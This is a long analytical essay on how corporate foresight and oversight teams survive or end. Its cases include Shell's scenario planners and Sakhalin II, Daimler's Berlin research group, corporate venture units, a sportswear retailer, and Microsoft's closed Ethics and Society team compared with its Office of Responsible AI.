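The most detailed study of whether scenarios improved Shell's decisions concerns a gas project. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) covers Shell's business in Russia from 1994 to 2016. It draws on company documents, press reports and 26 interviews with Shell managers and outside experts, conducted between 2002 and 2010. Vecchiato compared what the scenarios contained, what managers said they believed, and what Shell then did.

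In 1994 Shell and its partners signed a contract with the Russian government for Sakhalin II, a project to develop two fields off the island of Sakhalin, one holding mainly oil and the other mainly gas. By the early 2000s Shell had to decide whether to develop the gas field. In one of its global scenarios, gas became the world's main fuel, and in the other, oil stayed dominant for another two decades. In one of its scenarios for Russia, Vladimir Putin's new government continued to welcome foreign investors, and in the other it became more nationalist.

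Vecchiato lists several events that Shell's planners did not foresee. The Russian state took control of the gas company Gazprom, gave it a monopoly on gas exports, and arrested the oil billionaire Mikhail Khodorkovsky. The project's cost rose from $10 billion to $20 billion. In September 2006, a Russian ministry suspended the project's environmental licences and halted its pipelines.

He argues that the scenarios helped anyway. They had convinced managers that profits would depend on owning pipelines and a plant for liquefying gas, and that the government's ambitions were the main obstacle to completing both. So when the licences were suspended, managers could quickly see what was at stake. By December 2006, Shell and its Japanese partners had agreed to sell Gazprom just over half of the project for $7.45 billion. Shell's stake fell from 55% to 27.5%, and Gazprom was to take over as operator.

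The government then reinstated the licences, and exports began in 2009. For almost a decade Shell was the only foreign company producing and exporting gas from Russia. ExxonMobil, which ran a neighbouring project, refused Gazprom's terms and was still arguing about the price of its gas in late 2017.

The comparison with ExxonMobil is the best part of Vecchiato's case, but he did not study what ExxonMobil's managers believed. They had presumably read about Khodorkovsky too. They may have expected the same behaviour from the Russian government as Shell's managers did and decided to resist it, which would mean the companies differed in bargaining rather than foresight.

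Writing scenarios in opposed pairs also makes it likely that one of each pair will look right afterwards. Vecchiato calls the managers' beliefs correct because events confirmed them, and he treats Shell's commercial success as proof that the scenarios worked, but a company could get the same result by guessing well or following the news.

Shell's actions in 2003 are harder to reconcile with his argument. Its managers were already worried about a more nationalist government, so they asked that government for a letter promising to honour the contract. Once they had it, they began a construction phase that they expected to cost $10 billion. The scenario had influenced what they asked for, but they still put a very large asset where the state could take control of it. Many analysts regarded the 2006 deal as a capitulation. Accepting Gazprom may have been Shell's best option by then, but Shell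 may have been in that position because it had ignored part of the warning three years earlier.

Within days of Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Shell announced that it would leave its partnerships with Gazprom, including Sakhalin II. It took charges of about $3.9 billion on its Russian business in its next results. The investment may still have been worthwhile. Sakhalin II earned profits of between $2 billion and $4 billion a year in the years for which Vecchiato gives figures. If that was typical of 2010 to 2021, Shell's 27.5% share of the profits for that period was roughly $7 billion to $13 billion.

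Shell's exit does count against Vecchiato's measure of success. He treated the deal with Gazprom as foresighted partly because it had won the Russian government's support and allowed Shell to plan an expansion. But that government controlled Gazprom, and the scenario had identified its ambitions as the danger. Shell reduced the risk of interference for about 15 years by depending more heavily on the state.

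### Executives and outsiders

Andersson's history raises the possibility that Shell's scenarios were never mainly meant to improve its decisions. She argues that Shell took them up because OPEC and the Club of Rome, whose *Limits to Growth* appeared in 1972, were telling the world that oil was a limited resource. Scenarios allowed Shell to picture a future in which markets and innovation overcame such limits and multinational companies kept the world stable. In her reading, the scenarios nearly always contrasted an attractive world of open markets with a bad one run by governments.

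She has strong evidence that Shell had outside audiences in mind. Shell gave early scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC. A 1979 planning document about large industrial projects discussed how to overcome local resistance by involving people in the planning, even where they might see this as manipulative. Her argument about the scenarios' main purpose is more open to question. Many papers in the archive are undated and unsigned, and it is hard to explain why Wack and his colleagues gave presentations to Shell's own managers if the real audience was outside Shell. She is careful to say that the papers she saw neither show nor rule out that Shell tried to dismiss early warnings about climate change.

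Since 1992, Shell has published short versions of its scenarios, after giving its own managers time to benefit from them. Its scenario planners had usually avoided favoring one future over another, but in 2008 the chief executive publicly backed the scenario called Blueprints, in which countries and companies acted on emissions, over one called Scramble. Some members of the team thought Shell should have stayed neutral.

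By 2018 Shell was publishing a single scenario, Sky, in which the world reached net-zero emissions in 2070. In *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* (Hiar, 2020), critics said that Shell now used scenarios to shape the debate about climate policy and made slow change look like the only realistic option. Publishing only one scenario is hard to distinguish from arguing for a policy. Kupers said in the same article that scenarios also got Shell's executives into conversations with prime ministers and kings, which would have gone less well if the executives had begun by asking for permission to drill.

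Public relations can't fully explain the team's survival. The team had already lasted a quarter of a century when Shell began to publish scenarios regularly, and van Wachem became its supporter because of a claim about the oil business. The 1980s also fit poorly with the idea that a team is safest when it has no influence. Shell's executives were ignoring the scenarios then, and they considered closing the team instead of keeping it for appearance (decoupling), perhaps because it had few outside admirers to impress. The published scenarios are now famous, which probably gives the team some protection that it lacked in 1985.

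There is also some evidence of influence, mostly concerning things Shell didn't do. Jefferson writes that the scenarios mainly reduced unjustified enthusiasm for large investments. In 1981, for example, senior managers wanted reasons to expand oil refining, and he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk the planners out of it.

A more recent example is Shell's sale of its Canadian oil-sands business for $7.25 billion. Fortune (2018) linked the decision to internal studies in which the scenario team had concluded that world oil demand might peak in as little as a decade. Shell was also selling about $30 billion of assets after buying the gas company BG, so it might have sold the oil sands anyway.

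Bentham ran the team until 2022, according to ICAEW's *How scenarios help navigate an uncertain world*. His 16 years were far longer than most of his predecessors' terms. The team continued after he left, and in 2025 Shell published three new energy scenarios that considered, among other things, how artificial intelligence might change economic growth and electricity demand. The unit and its function have therefore survived for about 60 years, through several changes of leader and at least one change in how the whole company was run.

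The team's present influence is much less clear. Shell says on its website that the scenarios are one of many inputs to its thinking and are not its strategy or business plan. Lawyers would want a listed company to say something like this however much influence the scenarios had, because investors might otherwise treat a scenario as a promise.

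## Daimler's research group and eleven other firms: where a foresight team sits

Shell's scenario team worked in the planning department, close to the directors it wrote for. Daimler-Benz, the German maker of Mercedes cars and trucks, founded a similar group in 1979 but based it in West Berlin, about 500 kilometres from the Stuttgart headquarters. The company later made the group part of central research. Known for most of its existence as the Society and Technology Research Group, it worked for clients elsewhere in the company.

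Almost everything published about the group comes from people who worked there. *Technikfolgenabschätzung und Wirtschaft*, an essay on technology assessment in business by Eckard Minx and Harald Meyer, describes the group's origins. Minx joined in 1980 and ran the group from 1992, and Meyer joined in 1981. The fullest account by an outsider is the case study in Mendonça's *Futures Research at DaimlerChrysler* (2001), but it relies mainly on the group's own documents and an interview with Frank Ruff, one of its senior managers, who also commented on the work.

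### A research group with clients

The group began by studying how transport, the environment and society affect one another. In the 1980s its first head, a Dr Schade, adapted technology assessment, a method of advising governments on the side effects of new technology. He argued that a company should start from its products rather than from a technology, and let its own interests guide the work. The group then looked for indirect and delayed effects of products, including effects on society, so it was partly a risk team. Some people in industry called technology assessment "technology arrestment", but Minx and Meyer presented their version as a way to avoid losses and find better products.

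By 2001, after Daimler-Benz had merged with the American carmaker Chrysler, the group had 35 researchers, among them sociologists, historians, philosophers and engineers. They made up roughly one in 800 of DaimlerChrysler's research and development staff of about 28,000. The group had completed nearly 100 projects since 1979, or four to five a year. Its main clients were the company's divisions, which made cars, trucks, aircraft and trains and sold financial services. It also worked for suppliers and other firms that didn't compete with DaimlerChrysler.

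A project often started with something that worried a manager or one of the analysts. According to Ruff, such projects in business usually lasted three months to a year. The team listed the factors that could affect the topic and set aside those whose course was nearly certain. It ranked the rest by importance and uncertainty, then worked out how strongly each one influenced the others. In a hypothetical study of small city cars, the oil price would be a "driver" if it affected parking rules and demand but neither affected it. Demand would be "driven" because it would mostly respond to other factors. A factor that strongly influenced others and was strongly influenced by them was critical, because a change in it could spread through the whole system.

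From this the team built at least two scenarios, one continuing present trends and the other as different as possible. It then considered which sudden events could break the trends, and finished by making recommendations. Clients took part throughout because, Mendonça reports, managers may reject scenarios altogether if nobody carefully challenges their assumptions.

It is unclear who paid for the group's projects. The group called the divisions its customers, which suggests that they did, but Mendonça gives no payment terms, and central research may have covered the cost. A group that relies on fees loses income when the divisions cut spending, whereas a centrally funded one depends on the head of research.

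In either case, a steady flow of commissions would have helped with a problem Ruff described in a chapter of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization's *International Practice in Technology Foresight* (2002). Companies often expand their monitoring during or after a crisis, he wrote, but once they have an analysis and contingency plans, top managers turn to other subjects and nobody updates the work.

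A documented case of the group changing a particular product is hard to find, and Mendonça names none. The closest is Minx and Meyer's report that DaimlerChrysler used the group's assessments several times to help set priorities for research and development, but they don't say which projects gained or lost. They also concede that this kind of assessment was still largely an aspiration in business, and that it conflicted with plans to raise short-term profits.

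Secrecy could explain part of the silence. Minx and Meyer argue that assessing future products creates knowledge competitors could use, so firms will keep outsiders away from it. Successes would then stay hidden along with failures. But the group's members had good reason to publicise even an old success that competitors could no longer exploit.

Minx and Meyer thought such work should belong to a temporary team of the managers whom a decision affected, rather than to an ordinary department or a staff office. These managers would study the likely consequences, make the decision and carry it out themselves, using the method and social science supplied by the Berlin group. This would remove the gap between analysis and response, because the same people would do both. It would also leave managers who might want to sell a product to judge its risks.

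### What became of the Berlin group

The group survived the Chrysler merger of 1998 and kept expanding for a while. Daimler-Benz had opened a research centre in Palo Alto, California, in 1995, partly to pick up social trends abroad, according to a company press release. Ruff counted about 40 researchers in his 2002 chapter, and slides by a colleague, Waschke (2003), in *Der mobile Mensch*, list offices in Berlin, Palo Alto and Kyoto. A market research company also split off from the group in 2002, according to EUREF's *Factworks*. It was still working for outside clients years later, so there was evidently a market for the group's skills.

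Ruff (2006), in *Corporate foresight*, described a mature group with five fields of work: long-term markets, future customer needs, the evaluation of innovations, changes in business processes and organisation, and general monitoring. Markets and customers are more prominent in this list than in accounts of the group's founding, which stress the environment and society. The work may have moved closer to what the divisions wanted, or Ruff may have been writing for readers interested in management.

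At least one member, Alexander Mankowsky, who had joined in 1989, moved to Stuttgart in 2006 to work more closely with design, research and development. His speaker biography for re:publica, a digital-culture conference in Berlin, still placed his field of work within the Berlin institute. Daimler thus put a specialist beside the engineers without dissolving the central group, a milder step than the embedding that AI companies have argued over.

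The group also survived Daimler giving up control of Chrysler in 2007. In April 2013 Automotive World still described Mankowsky as a futurologist at the Society and Technology Research Group. Daimler's head of research said at the same event that the company studied social trends because it needed to recognise them early and sift out those relevant to a carmaker. Davis (2013) also reported his remarks in *Mercedes-Benz Participates in Future Talk Berlin*.

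The name is hard to find after that. Slides that Mankowsky presented in 2014 or later give his unit as "Futures Studies & Ideation". In May 2015 he was still Daimler's futurologist and was about to give a talk on a self-driving research car, according to The Auto Channel's *Searching and Finding* (2015). Ruff was still publishing on foresight in the car industry that December, when his *The advanced role of corporate foresight in innovation and strategic management* (2015) appeared in a journal. By February 2019 he was a senior manager of a Daimler unit called "PIONEERING NeXt", according to Rohrbeck Heger's *What's next when it comes to leveraging foresight?* (2019).

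There seems to be no public announcement of the group's end, so it is unclear whether Daimler closed, renamed or divided it. The group lasted at least 34 years as a unit. Two of its members were still doing related work at Daimler afterwards, which suggests that some of its function survived. Its fate could easily be confused with that of Lab1886, a separate Daimler unit that tried out new businesses such as car-sharing. Kirsner (2020) reports in *Mercedes Lays Off Staff at Innovation Centers, Seeks Outside Partners* that, according to former employees, more than 100 people had lost their jobs at Lab1886.

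### Four places to put foresight

Few firms keep a group of 40 researchers for foresight. Most have to decide where to put a much smaller one. *Four archetypes of organizing corporate foresight at the intermediate maturity stage* (2025) covers eleven large companies facing that decision. They had some foresight practices, but in firms at this stage the work often lacks legitimacy, meaning that colleagues don't yet accept it as worth time and money. The study combined 43 interviews with a survey and workshops, and found four ways of organizing the work.

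Two of the researchers, Pihlajamaa and Komonen, summarise the arrangements for managers in *Future-proofing your business*. They work at VTT, a Finnish research institute. With two colleagues, they also wrote a longer chapter, *Organising systematic foresight*, for VTT's guidebook *Organising Corporate Foresight*.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | Staff in a department such as research or strategy, alongside their usual jobs | A clear purpose and a ready use for the results | Misses change outside the department's concerns and has little influence at the top |
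| Independent unit | Full-time specialists | Time for deep analysis, and contacts across departments | Can lose touch with the business and has to justify its existence |
| Executive team | The chief executive and senior colleagues, with material from specialists and consultants | The people who interpret the findings also make the decisions | Urgent business crowds it out, and other staff may hear little of it |
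| Shared platform | Anyone in the firm who posts or reads material on a common system | Draws on many people and can catch early signs of change | Fills up with unsorted material, and employees have to change their habits |

Each arrangement wins acceptance differently. A single function can do so by improving a document that managers already need. At Valtra, a Finnish tractor maker, foresight feeds the technology roadmap, which affects long-term budgets. The executive team reviews the roadmap often, so nobody has to be persuaded to read a separate report. But people with other jobs may not know how much time to give to foresight when short-term targets are pressing.

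An executive team that does foresight itself needs the least persuading, because it has chosen to do the work. At Ponsse, which makes forestry machines, the chief executive runs scenario planning with the finance department, and the company rewrote its scenarios after war broke out in Ukraine. Executives then have difficulty turning broad conclusions into guidance the rest of the firm can use. This arrangement also looks vulnerable to a change of chief executive.

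An independent unit has the hardest task, particularly in a firm that judges everything by financial measures, because much of the unit's output is qualitative. The lift manufacturer KONE has such a unit, which tries to involve the strategy department, the business lines and customers in its work. People are more likely to use a finding they helped produce, which is partly why Shell's planners interviewed executives.

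People come to accept a platform by using it. At Orfer, which makes robotic systems for handling materials, any employee can post an observation, however small. VTT warns that a platform can become a "dumpster" of information unless someone refines the material for particular groups. A platform could also survive for years without affecting a decision, because a neglected website costs little to keep.

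The researchers treat all four arrangements as starting points. They looked for "windows of opportunity," when a firm can extend its first arrangement and so win wider acceptance. A department that already does some foresight might add a small independent unit to look beyond its daily concerns. An independent unit might need closer ties to the business, and a platform might need specialists to help improve what people post. Pihlajamaa and Komonen advise firms to begin with whoever stands to benefit most and use a success there to expand.

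This advice is sensible, but the study is too small to show which arrangement lasts longest or changes the most decisions. It covers eleven firms across four arrangements, an average of fewer than three firms per arrangement, with about four interviews per firm. The evidence is largely what people in those firms told the researchers, and VTT also offers firms help with foresight.

Foresight may fail differently under each arrangement. A firm can close an independent unit in a single budget round, and the closure will be obvious. Foresight work inside a department has no unit of its own to close, but it can shrink a little each year as other duties take over.

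### Building from the edge inward

Andy Hines reached a similar conclusion as a consultant in the 1990s, when he found that clients understood his work but couldn't get their colleagues to use it. He decided that firms needed an in-house futurist, looked for such a job in 1997, and found none advertised. He then created the role for himself at Kellogg, the cereal company, and later at Dow Chemical. In 2010, in-house futurists still made up only 18% of the 197 non-student members of the Association of Professional Futurists.

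Hines (2012), in *The Role of an Organizational Futurist in Integrating Foresight into Organizations*, calls his method "permission futuring". He looked for a colleague with a problem, helped to solve it, and used the credit to ask for permission to explore another. A supporter inside the firm first persuades someone to sponsor one project. If it goes well, the futurist promotes the work more widely and does further projects. A formal place on the organisation chart comes last. Daimler, by contrast, founded its group first and then let it find uses for its work.

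Hines's reason for starting at the edge is that people in an organisation rarely question routines that work, and foresight challenges both the routines and the interests of those who benefit from them. Early on, he argues, leaders need only tolerate the work "under the radar". A small project threatens few people, and each satisfied client would presumably object if the firm stopped the work.

Other practitioners want to begin at the top. Burmeister, Neef and Beyers (2004), in *Corporate Foresight*, a book from a German foresight consultancy, say the work can't succeed without clear backing from top management. They agree with Hines that it often starts with one isolated person, but warn that it probably won't last unless enthusiasm spreads. The two views are largely compatible, since a futurist can start with small projects and still need a sponsor before asking for a budget. Starting at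 the top is faster, but much can then depend on one executive, as it did at Shell.

A deeper disagreement is over how involved futurists should be in an organisation's daily business. Hines quotes van der Steen and colleagues, who argue that people studying the future must stay somewhat apart, but Hines wants the futurist in the middle of it, aware of office politics and willing to use them.

He acknowledges that his evidence comes mostly from his own career. He says he aimed to improve understanding of the role and did not try to prove cause and effect. He adds that nobody has decisively shown that foresight delivers what it promises.

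Permission futuring is also a poor fit for anyone whose job is to bring bad news. A manager who wants help launching a product has little reason to commission a study of whether to cancel it. The Berlin group had a similar problem, since one of its guiding principles was to put the client's goals at the centre. A team that has to question a client's plans needs someone other than the client to authorise its work.

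## Three closed venture units and a sportswear retailer: how units end

Studies of how foresight teams like Daimler's end seem to be rare. Researchers know more about a related kind of team, the corporate entrepreneurship unit. This is a separate group that a large firm sets up to build new business by developing its own ventures, working with start-ups or buying stakes in them. *Rise & Fall of Corporate Entrepreneurship* (Lang, Ortt and colleagues, 2025) examines why firms close these units.

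A venture unit shares two of a foresight team's weaknesses. Its results come years after the spending, and it depends on a senior sponsor for money and for help from the rest of the firm. Unlike a foresight team, it eventually has to earn money. This makes its purpose easier to justify, but it also makes executives more likely to compare it with the firm's established businesses, which already have sales.

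Alberto Onetti, an innovation adviser, told Global Venturing that a firm can simply shut a start-up programme, but that closing a unit with a portfolio of investments is more complicated. A foresight team has no portfolio, so it is presumably among the easiest teams to close.

### Three explanations for a closure

Lang and colleagues began by looking at closures from three theoretical perspectives. They found eleven possible reasons for closure and merged those that overlapped, leaving seven.

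Executives who see the unit as an investment may find that it costs more, produces less or takes longer than planned. The paper covers delay in the most detail. A radically new product usually takes several projects, and firms try and abandon different versions in small markets before one of them spreads. Managers tend to expect a single project that ends in a launch, followed by steadily rising sales, so a unit making normal progress will look late to them.

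Other reasons involve resources and politics. The unit may have to borrow purchasing, accounting or sales staff from departments with other priorities. Its sponsor may lose confidence in it after a failed project, and a new sponsor may not care about a predecessor's prestige project. Large firms also tend to run several such units at once, which may duplicate each other's work unless someone coordinates them.

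The remaining reasons concern goals. Executives normally control a department by setting targets and measuring results against them. This works badly if the targets are for sales and profit when the unit can so far produce only knowledge, or if the firm has no measure of what the unit has learned. Some units have only a vague mission. That makes sense at the start, when nobody knows what the unit will find, but the unit and its executives may then have different ideas of success without noticing.

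### Three German units

A family-owned maker of adhesive materials, with about 1,000 employees, started a unit in 2017 after its advisory board asked for a vision of the future. Five people got a credit card and a project budget to explore digital business models, but no targets. They set their own goals and kept them "under the radar" so that they could work more freely. Hines also advised in-house futurists to start quietly, but with small projects that each solved a colleague's problem, whereas the adhesives team spent two years on prototypes for one large idea.

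The unit's leader thought the job was to carry a few promising ideas to market, as a start-up would. Management thought it had set up a think tank and expected a prototype every two weeks. The leader then proposed spreading the risk by betting on "ten horses at the same time". Management, which usually ran one project at a time and expected to earn its money back in two and a half years, would not support the plan. The unit closed in 2019, apparently before that payback period had passed. Its leader said afterwards that a quick, visible success would have won it more supporters.

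An automotive company with about 100,000 employees ran its unit from 2016 to 2020. The board at the time wanted to open the company to new business models. When several departments set up similar units, the central one had to justify its existence and moved to long-term topics. It had brought in top executives to gain standing and access to budgets, but weak projects then became hard to stop because nobody wanted to end something a senior person had proposed.

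Then a new chief executive arrived who wanted to strengthen the core business and cut costs. The new management reviewed the unit by its headcount and cash flow, and it had little to show on those measures. Adapting would have required a third redesign, with fewer technology experts and more people who could put ideas into practice. Frustrated staff were leaving, and the company sold the unit. The earlier sponsors had protected the unit but probably also made it more vulnerable, because the weak projects it kept for their sake would have looked like waste to the new management.

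The third unit belonged to another automotive company, with about 150,000 employees, and invested in start-ups. The pandemic delayed its launch from 2020 to 2022, and the unit closed in 2024 after investing in two start-ups and three venture capital funds. It had a direct assignment from the chief executive and the finance chief, and it met its targets. But the industry's outlook worsened, and management cut activities that would not bring in money reasonably soon, while stakes in start-ups typically take more than five years to pay off.

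These cases added a change of strategy and economic pressure to the list of reasons. Lang and colleagues also distinguish *factual failure*, where a unit misses explicit goals, from *perceived failure*, where it disappoints people who never stated their expectations. None of their cases is a clear example of factual failure. The adhesives unit and the unit that was sold had no clear targets to miss, and the start-up investor met its own. Clear goals might have helped the adhesives team defend itself, but they did not save the start-up investor.

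The paper is conceptual and uses the cases only as examples. Its evidence is mostly interviews, about six hours in total, with people who had led or worked in the units. None were with the executives who closed them. Lang and colleagues note that where goals were vague, management's subjective judgement always went against the unit. But they had chosen only units that closed, so their sample could hardly have included a case where that judgement favoured the unit.

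They also expect that more cases would reveal more reasons, and imitation is probably one. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Do So Many Corporate VCs Die Young?* describes a study of 70 American IT firms by Vibha Gaba and Gina Dokko, which found that firms tended to drop their venture units when others did, whatever their own results. Firms were less likely to abandon units that had invested frequently. They more often abandoned units staffed by insiders, though the researchers had expected those units to last longer because insiders could manage executives' expectations.

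### How long such units last

Lang and colleagues write that many firms close their units after three to four years. They don't say how many firms, and two of their three cases lasted only about two years, but lifespans in larger samples are close to their estimate. In *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, Ma traced 381 units that publicly traded American companies set up between 1980 and 2006 to invest in start-ups. The median unit lasted four years, and 46% invested for three years or fewer. About 27% lasted more than ten years.

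Hill and Birkinshaw (2014), in *Ambidexterity and Survival in Corporate Venture Units*, surveyed the heads of 95 units in 2001. By December 2003, after the dotcom crash, 22 of those units had closed. This count understates the losses, because the researchers had started with a list of 447 units, mostly from a 2001 industry directory, and found that 120 were already inactive.

They attribute early closures mostly to timing. Venture capital funds usually need seven or eight years to show a return, while the chief executive of a large company lasts about six on average. Even a unit founded on a chief executive's first day would therefore often face a successor before it had results to show. Hill and Birkinshaw found that units were more likely to survive if they both built new capabilities and used the firm's existing ones. Units with strong ties to senior executives, other business units and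 outside venture investors were better at doing both.

### When the sponsor changes

Practitioners tend to see a new chief executive as the main danger. Venture units often don't survive their first change of chief executive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Steer Clear of Corporate Venture Capital Pitfalls*. Onetti told Global Venturing that a new chief executive in a way erases what came before. Some unit heads leave before this can happen. The head of Boeing's venture arm took the unit out of the company after seeing two fatal crashes, the pandemic, heavy new debt and changes in management combine.

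The largest dataset doesn't support this view. Ma found that the parent firm's research helped explain when firms ended their units, while a change of chief executive and the success of the start-ups they had backed did not. Companies tended to start a unit after their patents had declined in number or quality, and to end it once their patents had recovered. Ma concludes that the units were temporary, and that firms closed them after learning what they needed from the start-ups. If Ma is right, many closures were signs of success, whereas Lang and colleagues considered such closures an exception.

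But patents can't show what executives were thinking. When a firm's research has recovered, its executives may have learned what they wanted to learn, or they may have stopped worrying, which is how Rohrbeck and Kum explained why successful firms were less prepared in 2008. Either explanation would fit the pattern in Ma's data.

A change of sponsor could also matter a great deal without showing up in an average, because some new chief executives may close units while others save them. In January 2025, Intel, then under two interim chief executives, announced that it would spin off Intel Capital, the investment arm it had founded in 1991. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March, cancelled the plan in April. Garfinkle (2025) points out in *Intel’s spin off reversal puts Intel Capital at a crossroads* that Tan was a venture capitalist himself. But Tan also wanted the unit to turn existing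 investments into cash and be choosier about new ones, so it survived with a smaller role.

### Foresight worn away at a retailer

*Fading memories of the future* (2018) is about a company that lost foresight without closing anything. Mabodia, a pseudonym, was a chain of sportswear shops in the Benelux countries whose founder had let store managers make many of the decisions. An investment company bought the chain in 2004, when it had 27 stores, and changed little. In 2007 a British private equity firm took over and aligned Mabodia's procedures with those of its other sports companies. Every store got monthly targets for costs and turnover. Head office planned the staff rotas, and employees had to take breaks at set times even if the shop was busy.

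Foresight in this study means the ability to notice opportunities and problems early enough to act on them, which is more everyday than scenario planning. Store managers used it to prepare for demand as part of their ordinary work, so there was no unit to abolish. *Fading memories of the future* describes four ways the new routines gradually eroded it.

One was the *rhetoric of legitimation*, or how the new owners justified the changes. When managers objected, head office produced statistics that made the old methods look unproductive and backward, and dismissed some who resisted. Managers complained, for example, that shoe-care products counted towards a sales target only if they were on the same receipt as the shoes. One manager said customers often came back to buy them later.

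The study calls another *instrumental rationality*, which here meant trusting figures over experience. Head office used only the previous year's figures to suggest how one manager should staff the store for the next month, without knowing the store's circumstances.

Managers also faced *suppression of creative freedom*. One emailed head office several times about a broken door and heard nothing until he sent a quotation for the repair. Head office then told him he could not do things without its approval. According to the study, managers came to wait for instructions even on basic tasks.

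Finally, the owners imposed *solutions in search of problems*, introducing the group's methods without first finding out what was wrong with Mabodia's. Managers received plans as spreadsheets and filled in the blanks. Some plans had the wrong dates for school holidays or left them out, although holidays were among the busiest times.

One manager said she had always used her experience to anticipate the coming period without thinking about it, but now that she had to concentrate on targets, she had little time to think about the future. The managers said they could rarely look more than three months ahead. The study doesn't report how far ahead they had looked before the takeover, so it can't show how much this changed.

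The study covers one firm, and its account comes from the managers' side. It reports that fifteen managers agreed to take part, but later refers to twelve managers and to ten interviews. All of them had been in their jobs since before the takeovers and may have remembered that time too fondly. One complained that head office did not understand the need for everyone to work sixty-hour weeks when it snowed, but some of the staff may not have missed that flexibility. The company said its performance had improved greatly, and the study leaves open whether the new owners had understood the industry better than the managers did.

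*Cultivating strategic foresight in practice*, a study of innovation teams at three British software firms, offers some support for this. It also found that too much emphasis on formal, technical knowledge held foresight back. The study did not select firms for having been taken over, so the problem may not be limited to private equity.

### Closure by decision and decay through routine

When executives close a unit, an observer can usually identify the date, the decision-maker, the staff who lost or changed jobs and any buyer. People may disagree about the reasons, but they know that someone decided to close the unit, and a team that hears early enough can argue against the decision, as Shell's planners did.

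Unlike closure, decay does not happen at a single moment. At Mabodia, the store manager jobs and their titles stayed the same, but planning horizons got shorter, more decisions needed approval, forms left no room for local knowledge, and staff turnover was high. What the managers knew no longer changed decisions, even about their own stores.

Head office could defend each new rule as a way to save money, but part of the harm came from how the rules worked together. When a store switched a department from winter sports to camping, sales could fall for up to two weeks. The whole season's sales depended on the change, but the manager still had to explain the missed monthly target. A foresight team with a monthly quota of reports would be under similar pressure to put off slower work.

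A unit can also decay before anyone closes it. The automotive company's unit had lost its original purpose and some of its staff by the time the company sold it. Among the venture units in Ma's data that lasted eight years, the median unit went four years in a row without a new investment. A survey would have counted those units as alive throughout. They later started investing again, so a dormant unit isn't necessarily finished.

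Decay is probably harder to reverse than a decision to close. Tan could save Intel Capital by cancelling one plan. Mabodia's owners would have had to change the targets, rotas, approval rules and spreadsheets together, and then persuade managers to use their own judgement again after they had learned to wait for instructions.

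## Ethics teams at Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

In 2020 Microsoft had an Ethics and Society team of about 30 people and a separate Office of Responsible AI. Both were responsible for keeping the company's AI products from doing harm. Microsoft closed the Ethics and Society team in March 2023 but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which still oversees product reviews. Both teams worked under the same chief executive and during the same rush to sell products built on OpenAI's models, so comparing them rules out many explanations that a comparison between companies can't.

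### Two teams at Microsoft

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote company-wide rules and principles. Ethics and Society, a team that included engineers, designers and philosophers, helped product teams apply them. *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad* places the team in the Cognition group, which researched and built AI services. The fullest account of its closure is Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, based on interviews with employees and a recording of a meeting. One former member said that people would read the office's principles and not know how they applied, so the team showed them how and created rules where there were none. The team also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine the harm a product might do.

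In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same. But he said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of its work would happen inside the product teams. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned that Microsoft was closing the team as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 people.

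The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. A team in that position is easy to close, so the October cut may have ensured the team's closure even if Montgomery meant what he said.

Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI. Members of the closed team thought executives had lost interest in long-term questions once the company was racing to ship AI tools before its rivals. Both accounts can be true, because a company can employ more responsible-AI staff in total while closing the one team that looked at design across many products.

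Saving money on salaries is a less convincing explanation, because a company competing for search users could lose far more revenue from a delay caused by an ethics team than it spent on the team. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven members cost $300,000 a year, or $2.1 million in total. Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion of revenue a year. At that rate, if the team delayed a one-point gain by a week, Microsoft would lose about $38 million in revenue, or 18 times the team's annual cost.

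The best-documented example of the team's work is a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team warned that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for the work of artists whose names people searched for. According to employees, Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in several test countries anyway. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo. The team may have had some influence, but it couldn't make Microsoft adopt its remedies, even when it presented the problem as a business risk.

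| | Ethics and Society | Office of Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Apply the principles to product design and foresee harm | Write company-wide rules and oversee reviews of high-risk uses |
| Reporting line | Inside the AI organisation, which had to ship the products | A chief responsible AI officer, with a council of senior executives |
| Ties to product teams | Direct work with designers and engineers | Rules, reviews and a network of "champions" in product groups |
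| Gate authority | Apparently none | A part in reviews before release, but no clear power to stop one |
| Fate | Cut in 2022, closed in 2023 | Still operating in 2026 |

The reporting lines put the two teams in very different positions. The executives who decided the future of Ethics and Society were also responsible for getting products out quickly. The office had support from a Responsible AI Council, which Scott oversaw with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023). Scott was thus a sponsor of the surviving team and, by Montgomery's account, a source of the pressure that broke up the other. Support from a senior executive is too simple an explanation for the teams' different outcomes.

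The kind of work each team did probably mattered too. A company that wants one set of rules needs somebody at the centre to write them, and regulators and large customers ask to see them. Design advice is easier to hand over to product teams, at least in theory. It would also have been easier for executives to tell themselves that the work would continue without Ethics and Society than without the office.

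### The surviving office in 2026

Two months after the closure, Microsoft said it would hire more responsible-AI staff. In 2026 Smith and Scott still led the council, which met every quarter and included vice presidents from all parts of the business. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) also describes regular meetings between responsible-AI leaders and a committee of the board.

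The office's Sensitive Uses programme covers AI that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It has handled about 1,900 cases since 2019, including more than 450 in the year to June 2026, up from an average of roughly 240 a year before then. In that same year, Microsoft also reviewed almost 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

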